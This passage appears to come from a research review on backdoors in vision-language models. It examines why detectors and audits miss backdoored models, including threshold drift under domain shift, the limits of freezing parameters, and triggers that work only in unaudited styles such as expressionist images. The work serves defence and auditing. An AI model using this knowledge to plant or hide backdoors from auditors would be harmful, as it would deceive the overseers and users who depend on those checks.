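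A detector can also rank models perfectly in a new domain and still approve all the backdoored ones. Suppose that, with familiar classes, clean models have suspicion scores of 0.3 to 0.4 and backdoored models 0.6 to 0.7, so the defender sets the cut-off at 0.5. With new classes, every score falls by 0.3. Clean models now score 0 to 0.1 and backdoored models 0.3 to 0.4, so every model falls below the cut-off. A measure of ranking quality would show no loss, because the backdoored models still score higher than the clean ones. To reset the cut-off, the defender needs some models from the new domain that are known to be clean.

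### Fewer trainable parameters as a defence

Liang and colleagues propose limiting how many of a model's parameters tuning can change, a defence that requires no clean data. Their evidence comes from LLaVA, where they tuned only about three million parameters and no attack exceeded 3.20%. But LLaVA differs from OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 in much more than the number of trainable parameters.

The patch attack that succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 in *BackdoorVLM* fits their explanation, since that experiment tuned far more of the model's parameters. But it also changed which parts of the model were trained, so we can't tell whether the attack succeeded because of the number of parameters tuned.

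VLOOD partly tests whether training only a small number of parameters protects a model against backdoors. For BLIP-2, the attacker trains only the Q-Former, which passes information from the vision encoder to the language model, and freezes everything else. The backdoor still works almost every time, so freezing the language model and the vision encoder is not enough by itself. The Q-Former has roughly 190 million parameters, around sixty times as many as Liang and colleagues tuned in LLaVA. If training fewer parameters does protect a model, the protection must begin somewhere below 190 million.

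The location of the trainable parameters may matter more than their number. When Wang and Zhao froze the last layer of a ResNet-34 teacher during poisoning, its students' ASR rose from 93.67% to 98.67% with one type of distillation. With ten classes, that layer has only about 5,000 of the network's 21 million parameters. Freezing it presumably helped the backdoor transfer by forcing the teacher to store the association in its earlier layers, which the student imitates. The effect is small and concerns classifiers, but it goes against the idea that fewer trainable parameters mean a weaker backdoor.

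LLaVA may also have learned very little from the tuning. Unlike the base version of OpenFlamingo, it had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had less to gain from another set of image descriptions. If its captions of clean photographs barely changed, the restriction protected the model by making the tuning ineffective, and a developer could get the same protection by not tuning. The defence would be valuable if the captions improved as much as OpenFlamingo's while the backdoor failed.

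To find the cause, a tester could keep LLaVA, the patch, the target word and the data the same, and vary the number of trainable weights added to one component. If ASR rises with the number of weights, then the number matters. Adding the same number to different components would then show whether location also matters. The tester should report the gain in clean CIDEr alongside ASR for each run, and repeat the smallest size with more poisoned examples and longer training, because having few trainable weights may only slow the backdoor's learning. MiniGPT-4 would be a useful second model. It usually joins its vision and language parts with a single layer, which has about three million parameters in the smaller version, almost the same number as in the LLaVA experiment.

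Even a successful limit would protect only a victim who does the tuning. In the VLOOD and BackWeak experiments, the attacker trains the model and can change any of its parameters before publishing it.

### Audits in the wrong domain

Suppose an auditor has a captioning model and a suspected trigger, and tests the trigger on ordinary photographs because those are easiest to get. If the attacker poisoned expressionist images, the result might resemble the BadNets patch, with an ASR of 7.68%. In a test of 30 triggered photographs, the chance of not seeing a single banana caption is

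$$(1-0.0768)^{30}\approx 0.09$$

With 100 photographs, it falls to about 0.03%, and the auditor should expect seven or eight such captions. The auditor can detect the backdoor by comparing this result with the same photographs without the patch, where a rate of about 0.7% would produce one such caption at most. An auditor who only checks whether the attack "works" could miss the backdoor, because a rule that approves any model with an ASR below 10% would approve this one.

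A larger sample doesn't always help. After the same change of style, WaNet's ASR was 0.84%, and genuine bananas would account for about 0.7 percentage points of that. The auditor would need about 61,000 photographs with the trigger and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which might still have another cause. If the backdoor works on most expressionist pictures, ten of those would be more informative than all the photographs.

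A low attack success rate (ASR) in one domain can't show that a model is safe in another. If none of 500 triggered photographs produces the target output, the auditor can be 95% confident that the ASR on similar photographs is below about 0.6%. The calculation doesn't cover drawings, scans or photographs with unusual colours, where the ASR could be 100%.

How much this matters depends on who supplies the inputs. If the attacker needs the trigger to work in the victim's own photographs, perhaps by leaving an object in front of a camera, then a low ASR on such photographs makes the attacker less dangerous. But many systems accept pictures from anyone, and an attacker can upload an expressionist picture that already contains the patch. The ASR on honest users' pictures is then irrelevant, and the audit has to cover everything the system accepts.

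If the auditor has the suspect training set, it is the best place to look for the right domain. The auditor can hold back some examples before tuning and add the trigger to them afterwards, so that the test data resemble the attacker's. If the set combines several sources, the auditor should test each one separately, because an average could hide a backdoor from a small source. An auditor who has only the finished model has to guess the domain, but can at least vary the picture style, question wording and language. The auditor should also give all the same inputs to an untampered version of the model, to avoid mistaking the effect of a trigger like ADBA's for a backdoor.

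An auditor can detect some poisoned models without any trigger. Two models in the VLOOD comparison inserted the attacker's phrase into 32.8% and 69.4% of their captions for untouched COCO photographs. An auditor who read twenty captions from either model would almost certainly notice. VLOOD's own model never did this, so the check misses more capable attackers.

A repaired model also needs a new audit in more than one domain. Wu and colleagues measured the remaining ASR on OLID tweets, the same kind of text as the poisoned examples, which is the right first test. But the repair trains the model to ignore the trigger in a few dozen tweets, and the trigger might still work in a news article or an email. Testing the repaired classifier on news articles and emails that contain the trigger would show whether the backdoor is gone or only suppressed in tweets.
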